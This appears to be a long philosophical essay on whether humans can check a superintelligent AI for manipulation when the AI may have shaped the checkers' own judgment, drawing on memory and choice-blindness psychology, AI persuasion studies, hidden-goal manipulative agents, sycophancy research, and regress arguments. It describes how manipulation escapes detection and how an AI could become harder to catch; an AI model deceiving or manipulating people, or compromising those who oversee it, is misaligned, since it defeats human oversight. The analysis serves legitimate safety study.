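# Compromised verifiers and the regress in checking humans for AI manipulation

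## What is being checked, and where human judgment enters

A superintelligent AI outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task, including changing people's minds. Suppose humans and such a system agree that it may inform, advise and argue, but not manipulate. Someone then has to check whether the AI is keeping the agreement. Because manipulation acts on human judgment, and inspectors rely on their judgment to detect it, they have to consider whether the AI has altered that judgment. An inspector measuring factory smoke does not usually have to consider whether the smoke has changed his idea of clean air.

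A working definition of manipulation is influence that changes a person's beliefs, preferences or choices by means the person would reject after full disclosure. Philosophers dispute its boundaries because no simple test sorts the cases. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) explains that defining manipulation as hidden influence leaves out nagging and guilt trips, which are done openly, while defining it as non-rational influence includes graphic warnings about smoking, which few people would call manipulative. People also differ over which means they would reject.

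### A city and a panel of twelve

A city has given an AI authority over some of its affairs, and residents are debating whether to widen that authority. Over a year in which the AI talks with residents, support for widening it rises from 45% to 62%. A panel of twelve residents must decide whether manipulation caused the rise. The panel is the verifier, the party that judges whether manipulation occurred, and the AI is the suspect.

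The two percentages don't show whether the AI manipulated the residents. It may have done its existing work well and people noticed, or it may have made good arguments. It may also have found out what each resident was afraid of and used that fear to persuade them.

The panel can go wrong in two ways. It can miss manipulation that took place, in which case the city gives more power to a system that broke the agreement to get it. Or it can mistake an honest change of mind for manipulation, in which case a well-behaved AI is found guilty and thousands of residents are told that their considered opinion does not count. Reducing one error tends to increase the other. A panel that always finds manipulation will never miss any, but its findings are useless because they would be the same whether or not manipulation took place.

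The make-up of the panel already poses a difficulty. Suppose the city draws the twelve members by lot, and exactly 17 in every hundred residents moved from opposition to support while nobody moved the other way. The chance of drawing a panel with none of those people is 0.83 to the twelfth power, or about 11%, so roughly nine panels in ten would include at least one member who is judging how their own opinion changed. The real share is probably higher, since 17 points is only the net movement. Screening those members out would only partly help, because a resident can keep the same position all year and still change their view of what an AI may fairly do to win an argument.

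A verifier is compromised when the suspect has shaped its relevant judgment. All twelve members of a compromised panel could still be doing their honest best.

### The four steps of a check

Any check of this kind has four steps. Someone chooses a criterion, gathers evidence, interprets the evidence and acts on the verdict.

Panel members who agree on all the facts of a campaign could still disagree about whether it was manipulative, because the answer depends on the definition they use. Suppose the AI sent every resident a truthful message about the benefits of wider authority, and picked for each resident the benefit most likely to sway that person. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as especially influential, define manipulation as hidden influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. The residents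 saw the message but not how it was selected for them, so on this account the AI probably manipulated them. On a second family of accounts, manipulation is trickery that leads someone into a false belief, an unfitting emotion or misplaced attention. The answer then depends on whether the chosen benefit deserved the attention it got. On a third approach, manipulation is pressure short of coercion, and the campaign was not manipulative because the AI applied no pressure.

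AI researchers have tried to give the criterion more structure. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) describes four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. An analyst can study incentives without asking any resident how they feel. The analyst draws a causal influence diagram, which is a graph linking an AI's decisions, the things those decisions affect and the AI's reward, and then looks for a path that runs through people's opinions. In the city, there is an obvious path if the AI's reward depends on how much authority it holds, because its messages affect opinions, which affect the vote, which affects its authority. Finding an incentive doesn't show that the AI acted on it, though, and a human still has to decide what belongs in the diagram.

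*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire. The criterion is appealing because it seems observable, but a test for covertness would not flag an AI that openly nagged the city for a year.

If a compromised panel is in charge of this first step, its members have had a year of messages fitted to their concerns and may have come to regard the fitting as good service. If so, they will sincerely write a criterion that permits it. The working definition does not prevent this, because it depends on what residents would reject, and the AI may have changed that too. Residents might have objected to the whole campaign a year ago but not mind it now, so somebody has to decide which of these views counts.

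Gathering evidence takes human judgment even though it looks more mechanical, because people decide which records to request, whom to interview and how to word the questions. Interviews are a natural starting point, but they are not enough, because residents cannot report what they did not notice. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on exposing manipulative tactics in language models, describes the most dangerous manipulation as the kind whose targets do not fully realize how or why their judgment is shifting. An AI could spoil this step without forging anything, simply by making the panel feel that the public speeches were the important part and that reading thousands of private conversations would waste everybody's time.

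To interpret the results, the panel then needs a baseline, the level of support there would have been if the AI had behaved properly. There may not be a single such level. *The limits of corrigibility* describes a billionaire with only vague ideas of what makes a charity good, who asks an adviser to educate him and then help him choose. The adviser could stress administrative costs, tell moving stories, or push him toward effective altruism, the movement that tries to find where money does the most good. All of these fit his present half-formed values, but each would leave him with different values afterwards. Similarly, if the city's residents began the year with half-formed views about AI authority, the AI could have behaved honestly in several ways, and these need not all have led to the same level of support.

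A suspect AI could argue that some framing was unavoidable, so there is no reason to object to the framing it chose. Defenders of nudges (subtle, non-coercive influences deliberately built into other people's choices) sometimes argue this way, pointing out that a surgeon has to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies with the example of a man on a crowded subway car, where passengers are bound to bump into each other, who uses the crush to shove a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. The shove is still wrong even though some bumping was inevitable. This reply seems right, but the panel still has to tell a shove from a bump, often with only its own sense of what is normal to go on. If the AI has shifted that sense, its account of the year will sound to the panel like the reasonable one.

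The last step is acting on the verdict, which can go wrong even when the verdict is sound. If the panel splits seven to five, the new authority could either stand or lapse until the panel agrees, and the choice of default determines which of the two errors the city will tend to make. The panel could also find manipulation and excuse it. Some philosophers hold that a nudge can be justified even when it is manipulative, and a resident might likewise conclude that the AI cheated a little and the city is better off. That might be true, but residents whose preferences the AI has altered are badly placed to judge. Another familiar manipulative tactic is to make people doubt their own judgment so that they rely on the manipulator's advice. If the AI has done this to the twelve panel members, they may end up asking it what they should do.

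### Dai's two problems

Much of this worry goes back to "Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety", a 2018 post by Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk and philosophy. Machine-learning systems are known to fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs found or built to make a system go wrong, and under distributional shift, when the inputs stop resembling those in training. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be free of similar faults.

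His first problem concerns AIs that are "aligned", meaning that they try to do what their users want. Such an AI could still corrupt its users' values without intending to. It might give people so much power, or put them in such strange circumstances, that their moral development could not keep up. It might invent pleasures that some part of human motivation cannot resist, like a stronger form of social media addiction. If asked to find out what people most want, it would search for whatever gets the strongest response from them, which is also how one would search for an adversarial example. It might also produce a wrong but extremely persuasive moral argument while trying to help.

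*Strengthening the EU AI Act* includes intent among its marks of manipulation to separate systematic patterns from accidents. Intent here means only that the system can be understood as planning around the effects of its behavior. The working definition does not require intent, which affects what the city's agreement covers. If the AI accidentally found a way to influence residents' opinions that they would reject if they saw it, the panel should find manipulation, whatever the AI was trying to do.

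The second problem is deliberate manipulation. In a world of many AIs, some unaligned and others serving rival owners, each owner gains by using an AI to push other people's values in a convenient direction. Dai thought the attacker had the easier job. An attacker can measure success by checking whether the target has accepted the new values, so an AI can learn the task by ordinary optimization. A defender has to tell manipulation from useful information, and nobody knows how to specify the difference. People could protect themselves by cutting off all outside contact, even with other people, who may be passing on an AI's message, but this would severely limit their own moral development. Dai added that people with simple, settled values would have an advantage because they can tell their AI to block anything that might change their minds. Someone who is still morally uncertain would have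 to give up on learning to do the same.

In the comments, Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research, thought the analogy weaker than it looks. He argued that people have explicit reasoning as well as quick intuition, and should be able to use it to notice when something odd is going on. Dai granted that the two can cross-check each other and produce a useful feeling of confusion when they disagree. But they can also err in the same direction, as in motivated thinking, or one can produce enough confidence to override the other. He expected the safeguard to work against other humans much of the time but to fail under stronger optimization. Shah largely accepted that persuasive wrong arguments exist, but pointed out that explicit reasoning has worked well in environments far from the one humans evolved in. For the panel, the question is whether careful deliberation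 is enough protection. Shah's point about past success does not settle it, because neither side had much evidence about an opponent more capable than a human.

In a companion post, Dai listed moral and philosophical reflection among humanity's built-in safety mechanisms. A commenter objected that reflection is the dangerous part and gut instinct is the check on it, as when people instinctively reject mass killing even though a grand theory of society supports it. If the commenter is right, a panel told to set aside its first reactions and follow the argument would be discarding its best defense. But many of the tactics people call manipulative act directly on gut instinct, so relying on either faculty alone seems risky.

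Others doubted the priority of the problem more than its existence. One researcher on intent alignment (the project of getting an AI to try to do what its user wants) agreed that deliberating correctly is much harder than manipulating values, but thought the available remedies had little in common with those for software vulnerabilities. Shah suggested that safety work could grow along with AI capabilities and that this problem could be addressed later. He also saw deliberate corruption of values as one case of a wider danger, competition among powerful AIs, and thought it would be better to avoid that competition altogether. Dai replied that AIs might learn to cooperate or even merge, but probably on terms that reflected their prior bargaining power, which would disadvantage people with complex values.

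Another commenter asked how a value system could be wrong about itself when it supplies the standard. Dai said he had no formal answer. His intuition was that values make sense only in a limited range of situations and are more or less random outside it. He thought nobody should treat the random part as what a person really wants.

The objection closest to the city's predicament was a dilemma: either there are situations in which human values misfire and people can never tell, so no solution is possible, or people can tell, so they are immune. This seems too quick, because some people may be able to detect a misfire when others can't, and detection may come a year late or depend on having a record to compare against. A resident who could not see through the campaign in March might see through it the following January by looking back at last year's letters, but if the vote was in June, that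 would be too late to make them immune.

### The regress

The panel returns a clean verdict, finding that the rise in support was honest and no manipulation occurred. It would report this if the AI had behaved well, but also if the AI had shaped its members' judgment thoroughly enough. To find out which, the city appoints a second panel to examine the first. The second panel's members have lived in the same city for the same year, so the AI may have shaped their judgment too. A third panel would need a fourth for the same reason. If the city stops and asks a panel to vouch for itself, it is relying on that panel's judgment to establish that the same judgment is reliable. If the AI could have reached everyone who might do the checking, each check seems to need an earlier check of the same kind.

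## How people's judgment is changed without their noticing

The regress starts only if the AI can change the twelve panel members' judgment without their noticing. If members could usually tell, they could say so, the city could replace those affected, and nobody would need a second panel. Whether people notice such changes is a question about human psychology that researchers were studying long before chatbots existed.

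A panel member has three ways to notice that an AI has changed her judgment. She can compare what she thinks now with what she remembers thinking a year ago. She can ask where the reasons for her present view came from. Or she can ask whether the AI has treated her honestly and well. These can fail separately. She might remember her old opinion exactly but be wrong about why she gave it up, or know which argument convinced her without suspecting that the AI had tried fifty others on her neighbors.

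### Remembering the earlier view

In *Testing the Self-Perception Explanation of Dissonance Phenomena* (1970), Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell asked university students how much control students should have over the courses on offer. A week later the students wrote essays arguing against student control, and only some were given a choice about doing so. Half of the students then gave their current opinion, while the other half tried to recall their answer from the week before. Students who had written by choice moved toward the position in the essay, as psychologists expected from earlier experiments. More surprisingly, the answers that the recall group "remembered" matched the new opinions that the other half reported, and the recall group seemed to believe they had held those opinions all along.

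In *The Perception of Consistency in Attitudes* (1973), George Goethals and Richard Reckman surveyed high school students on a range of issues, including busing, the policy of sending children to schools outside their neighborhoods to integrate them racially. Later they put students who agreed about busing into small discussion groups. In each group, a well-prepared student secretly working for the experimenters argued the other side. The students' opinions shifted. The experimenters then asked them to recall their original answers, and warned them that they had kept the forms and would check. Students who had opposed busing remembered being much more favorable than they had been, and students who had supported it remembered, on average, having opposed it. A control group that had no discussion remembered its answers well.

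Michael Wolfe and Todd Williams (2018) found the same tendency using only a written text. In *Poor Metacognitive Awareness of Belief Change*, they recorded people's beliefs about spanking as discipline and later gave them a one-sided text for or against it. Readers were more likely to change their beliefs when the text contradicted them, and people tended to remember their initial beliefs as closer to their final ones than they had been.

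The control group in the busing study matters most for the city. Students whose opinions had not changed remembered them correctly, while those whose opinions had changed did not. If everyone remembered their past opinions poorly, all residents would be vague about what they thought last January, and the panel would know to discount their answers. But a resident whom the AI converted in June may sincerely claim to have always favored wider authority for it, just like a resident who always did.

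Suppose all of the city's current supporters, 62% of residents, say they already supported wider authority a year ago. Only 45% of residents did, so more than a quarter of current supporters (at least 17 of every 62) must be wrong, and the interviews don't show which ones.

People can also misremember in the opposite direction. In *Getting What You Want by Revising What You Had* (1984), Michael Conway and Michael Ross studied students who took a study-skills course that did not improve their grades. Afterwards, they remembered their old skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, which made the course look like a success. People seem to reconstruct an old view from their present view and their beliefs about whether they have changed. A resident who has become convinced that the AI manipulated everybody might therefore remember a change of mind that never happened.

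These were short studies, mostly of students, and many participants may not have thought much about the question before. Someone who has campaigned against AI authority for ten years would probably remember which side she was on. But if a city chooses a panel by lot, most of its members will not have campaigned on any issue.

### Knowing one's own reasons

The panel member could examine what her present opinion rests on instead of relying on her memory of January, but she would be using the same judgment that the AI may have changed. A writer for The Transmitter, a neuroscience publication, describes using AI to judge the tone of an email or to outline a piece, then checking for undue influence by asking whether it feels as though the AI is influencing the work. The writer compares this to asking a friend who has had four beers whether he is OK to drive.

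The best-known evidence against this kind of self-inspection is in Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, shoppers picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but from left to right, 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of shoppers chose them, so position had a large effect. Nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice, and almost everyone denied that it had affected them when the experimenters suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in such cases don't observe what caused their choice, but instead give a plausible theory of why someone would choose a pair of stockings, which an outsider who had never seen the stockings could also have given.

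Ben Newell and David Shanks dispute this reading in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014). If shoppers inspect the pairs from left to right and tend to prefer the latest one they have handled, they may really have chosen it because it felt better at the time. On this account, position helped cause that feeling but was nobody's reason for choosing, so a shopper who denied choosing by position was not wrong about her own mind. This may well be correct, but it doesn't help the panel much, because an AI that controlled the order in which residents met the arguments could use the effect just as well, and residents would still give honest but incomplete reasons.

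People can also miss manipulations much cruder than an ordering effect. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they found more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face, then asked people why they had chosen it. People noticed the switch at once on about 13% of these trials, and on no more than 26% even counting those who later said they had suspected something. The rest explained a choice they had not made, and some praised details, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. The researchers named the effect choice blindness.

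Hall, Johansson and colleagues used the trick on voters in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013). During a close Swedish election campaign, they surveyed voters on issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions, secretly altered the answers to put each voter in the opposite camp, and asked the voters to explain their views. The voters noticed only 22% of the altered answers, and 92% of the voters accepted the altered overall score as their own. When asked again how they meant to vote, up to 48% were willing to consider switching coalitions, compared with at most 10% in ordinary polls.

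The experiments undermine a natural method for the panel, which is to ask residents why they changed their minds and treat a fluent, sincere answer as a sign that the change was their own. The Swedish voters gave such answers in defense of positions that a stranger had assigned them a minute earlier. The experiments don't show that people have no political convictions, since the voters had no reason to suspect the clipboard, and being open to switching is much weaker than switching.

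### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

In October 2026, Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a trial that is much closer to the panel's work than the studies of faces and stockings. Its participants were professionals who used an AI while weighing evidence.

Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian press report, describes the study's design. The researchers recruited 61 analysts experienced in causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect. Fifty worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and eleven chose to work without an AI. They were asked to evaluate a fictional advisory program for farms and recommend whether to expand it or stop it. Each analyst had to make four decisions about method, such as how to measure productivity, what to compare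 the farms with, and whether to calculate results for every farm in the cooperative or only for those enrolled. Each decision had two reasonable options, and the researchers chose one at random and secretly instructed the agent to favor it. The agent was to argue for that option without misrepresenting the data, and to back down if the evidence went against it.

The analysts chose the agent's option in 86% of decisions. A coin flip determined which option the agent favored, so without any influence the figure should have been about 50%. An analyst took a given option about 86% of the time when the agent favored it and about 14% of the time when the agent favored the other one, a difference of 72 percentage points. Analysts who had stated a preference before hearing the agent's case switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with them, compared with 6% when it agreed.

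When the analysts later explained their decisions, 77% of them used arguments the agent had made earlier in at least one answer, sometimes in nearly the same words, while only 15% mentioned that the arguments had come from the AI. Of those who answered a question about the final recommendation, 52% thought it reflected their own judgment more than the agent's. Those who had followed the agent closely were about as confident in their conclusions as everyone else.

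The agent argued honestly for options that were all defensible, and accepting a good argument from a colleague is a normal part of the job, so this result doesn't show that fifty experts gave up their judgment without knowing it. Leaving out the colleague's name may be habit, since people seldom say where their reasons came from. UA.News' *Analysts chose AI’s position in 86% of cases* also points out that the trial covered a single task, with agents that the researchers had deliberately set up to take sides.

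The agent also had much less effect on the conclusion than on the methods. When it favored the all-farms approach, 54% of analysts recommended expanding the program to all farms, compared with 36% when it favored the alternative. With fifty analysts, that is a difference of four or five people. According to TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, the simplest test of the effect on the overall recommendation gave a p-value of 0.037. This is the probability of seeing a result at least that strong if the agent had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The main analysis, which adjusted for some of the participants' characteristics, gave 0.069. Both tests looked for an effect in only one direction, and testing in both directions would roughly double the p-values. The effect on the recommendation therefore remains uncertain, although the 86% is far too large to be an accident of analysis.

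Herdağdelen and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that the recommendation was tied more closely to the numerical results and to the program's effectiveness threshold. If so, the agent had the most influence where the analysts had the most discretion. The city's panel would have more discretion than the analysts at nearly every step, since nobody has given it a numerical threshold for manipulation.

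An agent's usefulness is also a benign reason to follow it. The analysts who used one finished in a median of 65 minutes and made serious methodological errors in 3 of 50 cases. Those who worked without one took a median of 90 minutes and made such errors in 6 of 11 cases. The groups are hard to compare because those who chose to work alone had less experience. Still, an expert has good reason to trust a useful assistant, and that trust makes it harder for her to see which of its suggestions were arbitrary.

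Feeling unsure is also an unreliable warning sign. TecnoAndroid also describes research by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro, who put difficult questions to 3,132 people in five experiments and always let them answer that they did not know. People who saw AI suggestions, all of them deliberately wrong, became far less willing to say they did not know. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without the AI, and their confidence nearly doubled. Paying people for right answers and penalizing wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly. A panel member misled by an AI may therefore not feel unsure enough to suspect it.

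### Judging the influencer

Suppose the panel member stops checking her own mind for influence and instead judges the AI by its conduct, asking whether it has been useful, honest and fair. Her answer is only as reliable as the standard she applies, and a year of pleasant conversations with the AI could have lowered that standard.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested how people rate an agent working against them. They gave 233 participants hypothetical dilemmas about either purchases or emotional troubles, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each dilemma had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, talked with an agent for at least ten turns, and rated them again. One group had a neutral agent. A second group had an agent with a hidden goal. It scored 100 points for getting the participant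 to favor one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other two, and nothing for the good one. A third group had an agent with the same goal and a list of established manipulation tactics.

In the emotional dilemmas, participants shifted to a harmful option in 12.8% of cases with the neutral agent and in about 42% with either manipulative agent. In the purchases, they did so in around 60% of cases with either manipulative agent. For the neutral agent, Sabour and colleagues report 35.8% in their abstract and 28.3% in their results, both well below 60%.

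Most participants nonetheless called the manipulative agents helpful. For purchases, 97.5% called the neutral agent helpful, compared with 86.8% for the agent with a hidden goal and 78.9% for the agent that also had the list of tactics. For emotional dilemmas, the figures for the neutral agent and the agent with only a hidden goal were almost the same, at 87.1% and 86.4%. These ratings contain some information, but not enough to determine whether an agent is manipulative.

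In the purchases, 13.2% of participants with the simpler manipulative agent and 28.9% with the tactical one mentioned signs of ulterior motives, while nobody with the neutral agent did. The researchers never asked about motives directly, so more participants may have been suspicious. Giving the agent a list of tactics roughly doubled the share of people who noticed, but did not increase the share who switched to a harmful option. An AI that learned from such results would probably drop those tactics and become harder to catch without becoming less effective.

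Flattery can push ratings in the wrong direction. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with users and validate them too much. Across eleven models, they found that AI affirmed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They then ran two experiments with a total of 1,604 participants. In one, people read a hypothetical conflict and an AI response to it. In the other, people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict of their own with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic version of a model.

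People who got the sycophantic responses rated themselves (or the person in the story) as more in the right, by about two points on a seven-point scale in the hypothetical case and one point in the live conversation. They were also less willing to apologize or repair the relationship. Yet they rated the sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Adjusting for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI made very little difference. The city therefore can't expect to solve its problem by using this kind of questionnaire to fill the panel with resistant people.

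Laboratory studies of flattery may not reflect how people use AI at home. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025, so that no researcher had to read private chats. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would give users false beliefs, replace their own value judgments or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI might confirm a delusion or invent information, appeared in 0.076% of conversations.

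A separate sample of over 500,000 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down is more telling for the panel. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had occurred. Approval was again above average where users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. It was well below average where they had acted against their own values, but the classifiers often recognized those cases by the users' expressions of regret. So approval stayed high unless people had already realized that something was wrong.

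The sample is limited because people choose whether to leave feedback, the ratings cover whole conversations, and no one knows how the same users would have rated a better answer. The classifiers also make mistakes. Most of this pattern probably did not come from an AI pursuing a plan, but an AI with a plan would benefit from it.

People can be just as content with a loss that nobody has tried to hide from them. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* describes an experiment in which AI agents bargained on behalf of human participants. Participants represented by a weaker model got worse prices, but rated their deals about as fair (4.06) as those represented by a stronger model did (4.05). They could not see the deal they would otherwise have got, just as the city's residents cannot see the year they would have had with an AI that kept the agreement.

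### How strong the influence is

People's poor awareness matters more if AI can move them more than slightly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that it can. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were chatting with a human or a machine. On British policy questions, 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points further. The debaters had picked the issues, had spent about eight paid hours on research and stood to win up to £1,000.

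Most of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching, during which they could see what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. They still lost to the AI by 4.1 points. They matched only an AI that the researchers had restricted to human speed and message length. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12, and across all the groups the number of claims closely tracked how far people's views moved. Whether the claims were true mattered less. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

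In the last experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised 14.7 pence more per person than professional canvassers did, and its effect was more than three times theirs.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organization Forethought, Linch (2026) accepts that AI wins these contests but doubts that the results show much about persuasion outside the lab. People's willingness to donate a fraction of a pound may be a poor guide to how they make larger decisions. Linch would also expect to see much more AI persuasion in the world if AI matched or exceeded professionals at all kinds of persuasion, including building relationships and shaping mass opinion, and he sees rather little. His best guess is that current AI's persuasive ability is somewhere between that of the median person and the median professional.

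Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, offers a reason for the gap. Laboratory participants are paid for their attention, which is scarce outside the laboratory. Simon also notes that in a study of more than 42,000 people in Britain, fitting the message to the person's attitudes and demographics did not make it much more persuasive. That counts against one fear about the city, where the AI picked a different benefit for each resident. The AI may have gained more by filling its messages with facts.

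The sceptics can also point to the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, who surveyed people again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. No effect on donations remained. So a single conversation has little lasting effect. The researchers don't know whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up. The city needs to know this because its AI talked with residents all year. The attention problem also hardly applies there, because residents come to the AI for things they care about, which it runs.

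Linch's point about the world is harder to assess because he relies on an overall impression of how much AI persuasion is going on. The studies above give reasons to distrust such impressions, since people who have been persuaded often don't report it. But large effects on votes, sales or donations would leave traces whether or not anyone noticed being persuaded, and so far there is little evidence of such effects. Linch also mentions evidence that laboratories may understate what models can do. Contractors for OpenAI rated arguments by the model GPT-4o at around the 78th percentile of human contributors to a Reddit debating forum. When researchers in Zurich covertly ran accounts using the same model on that forum, the accounts reached about the 98th percentile, partly by inventing identities such as a trauma counselor. The two figures measure different things, but ethical rules do keep most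 experimenters from testing a persuader that lies about who it is.

All of these systems are also much weaker than the superintelligence in the city, so the present evidence gives a rough lower limit on what it could do in conversation and very little information about the upper limit. The evidence does show that the size of the shift can't settle the panel's question. For support to rise from 45% to 62%, about 31% of the residents who did not support wider authority have to change their minds. In Hackenburg's experiments, between 24% and 34% of initial opponents had become supporters right after talking with one of the human persuaders, and 48% had after talking with the AI. Ordinary human argument, repeated often enough for its effect to last, might have produced the same rise.

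### What the experimenters could see

The participants in these studies were poor at noticing their own persuasion, but the experimenters could see it plainly because they had better information, not because they were cleverer. Goethals and Reckman had the original answer sheets. Johansson and Hall knew which photographs they had switched. Herdağdelen and colleagues knew how the coin had landed, and because a coin toss has no connection with an analyst's prior opinions, anything beyond an even split had to come from the agent. Someone with the right information can therefore detect influence that the person under it doesn't notice.

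A panel member's statement that the AI did not affect her should therefore count for very little, and a statement that it did should count for somewhat more. If each of twelve members had the same 13.2% chance of noticing as the shoppers with Sabour's simpler manipulative agent, and noticed independently, there would be about an 82% chance that at least one of them did. Nobody in the neutral group noticed anything of the kind. If only one member noticed, a panel that decides by majority would outvote her, and her warning would be lost. A far more capable AI would presumably give members less to notice, though, so the city could not take their silence as reassurance.

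Experimenters can't see everything either. An old answer sheet can show that a particular student changed his mind, but not whether the discussion that changed it was fair. The coin flip shows that the agent influenced the analysts as a group, but not which analysts would have chosen the same method anyway, so the city could not use it to decide which of its twelve panel members to replace. And Sabour and colleagues could count harmful choices only because they had decided beforehand which choices were harmful, while the city's residents are still arguing about that.

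The experimenters also had advantages that the city may lack. They chose the questions, kept the records and tossed the coins themselves, and they had not spent the previous year talking to any of the agents they were studying.

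## Whether the regress is vicious

The city seems to need a sound panel before it can find one. Whether that defeats checking altogether depends on a few assumptions, which are easier to examine one at a time:

1. Every test for manipulation uses human judgment at some point.
2. The AI may have shaped any human judgment.
3. A judgment that the AI may have shaped cannot certify anything until someone has checked it.
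4. Checking a judgment for the AI's influence is itself a test for manipulation.

If all four premises are true, nobody can certify that the AI kept the agreement, because any certificate would need an earlier one. Premise 4 is close to a definition, so avoiding the regress requires rejecting one of the other three.

The argument takes different forms depending on whom the city asks. The city could appoint panels without end, let one panel vouch for itself, or appoint fifty panels at once. But if all fifty agree, this may only mean the same AI has talked to all of them.

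*The Regress Problem* describes the "modes" of the ancient Greek sceptics, which include infinite regress, circular reasoning and assumption without support. The chain of panels is a regress, the self-examining panel reasons in a circle, and a city that just declared its first panel trustworthy would be assuming so without support. These three modes don't cover fifty panels that all answer to one influence, because they concern how people support claims in general, whether or not anyone is trying to fool them.

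### When a regress is vicious

Many regresses are harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* gives the example of the natural numbers, each of which has a successor. The series never ends, and few people see that as a problem. A regress becomes a problem when each member of the series has to get something from the next one. Suppose Anne borrows sugar from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi, and so on without end. Each person can explain where they got the sugar, but no one in the series had any to lend in the first place.

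Each panel likewise gets its trustworthiness from the panel that cleared it. If no panel is trustworthy independently of that clearance, adding more panels doesn't make any of them trustworthy.

The encyclopedia also describes an example from the philosopher Graham Priest that fits the city even better. He imagines an endless row of objects, each of which becomes active only if the one before it is active. They could all be active or all be passive, and nothing in the row explains which. Similarly, the panels could all be sound and correctly clear their neighbors, or all be compromised and clear them anyway, and the paperwork would look the same in both cases.

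Some philosophers find such a chain unobjectionable. Ricki Bliss argues that it explains why each member has the property in question, and that it is vicious only for someone who wants to know why any member has it at all. On her view, then, whether the regress is vicious depends on what the city wants to know. The chain is enough to explain who cleared the first panel, but the city wants to know whether anyone's judgment on this subject is still sound, and the chain can't establish that.

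The regress may be vicious even if no panel in the chain did anything wrong. Daniel Nolan, in *What's Wrong with Infinite Regresses?* (2001), argues that regresses can be vicious for several reasons, and that some are vicious only because their drawbacks outweigh their benefits. His *Infinite Barbarians* describes a vicious regress in which each step of the explanation is acceptable in principle. Asking a second panel to check the first is likewise sensible, and so is asking a third.

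A real city has too few people for an infinite regress of checks. In *Epistemic Circularity*, William Alston (1986) allows that a person might have infinitely many beliefs that support one another, but points out that nobody can carry out a demonstration with infinitely many steps. He adds that people have only a few kinds of sources to draw on, so anyone who keeps asking for support soon returns to a source they have already used. A city of 120,000 people would run out of new twelve-member panels after 10,000, and people would then be vouching for those who had vouched for them.

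Peter Klein, who defends infinite chains of reasons, has a way out that doesn't require a last panel. He holds that one claim can support another even if nothing has already supported the first. A good thermometer gives people a reason to think it is freezing even if nobody has tested the thermometer. Likewise, a sound panel's verdict is evidence about the AI even if nobody has checked the panel, so premise 3 is false. This seems right as far as it goes, but the city's panel may be compromised, and the city wants to know how much weight to give the panel's verdict.

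### Hume's disappearing confidence

A chain of checks could also fail gradually, by losing a little confidence at each step. In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume notes that people make mistakes even in arithmetic, so they should lower their confidence in any conclusion to allow for having reasoned badly. But their estimate of how often they reason badly may also be wrong, so they should lower their confidence again, and then again for the estimate behind that one. Hume thought that nothing finite could survive being reduced forever, so following logic all the way would lead to "a total extinction of belief and evidence".

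This is a mathematical mistake, because an endless series of doubts need not reduce confidence to zero. Suppose a person multiplies together the chances that each step is right. If the chance of error is always 0.1, her confidence falls below one half after seven steps, below a tenth after 22, and continues toward zero. But if the chances of error are 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and so on, halving each time, her confidence goes from 0.8 to 0.72 to 0.684 and settles near 0.65, however many steps she adds.

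The chances of error have to shrink quickly. If they are 1/10, 1/11, 1/12 and so on, confidence falls to one half after nine steps and to a tenth after 81, and it keeps falling toward zero. Confidence levels off above zero if and only if the chances of error add up to a finite number, as they do in the halving series, where the total is 0.4.

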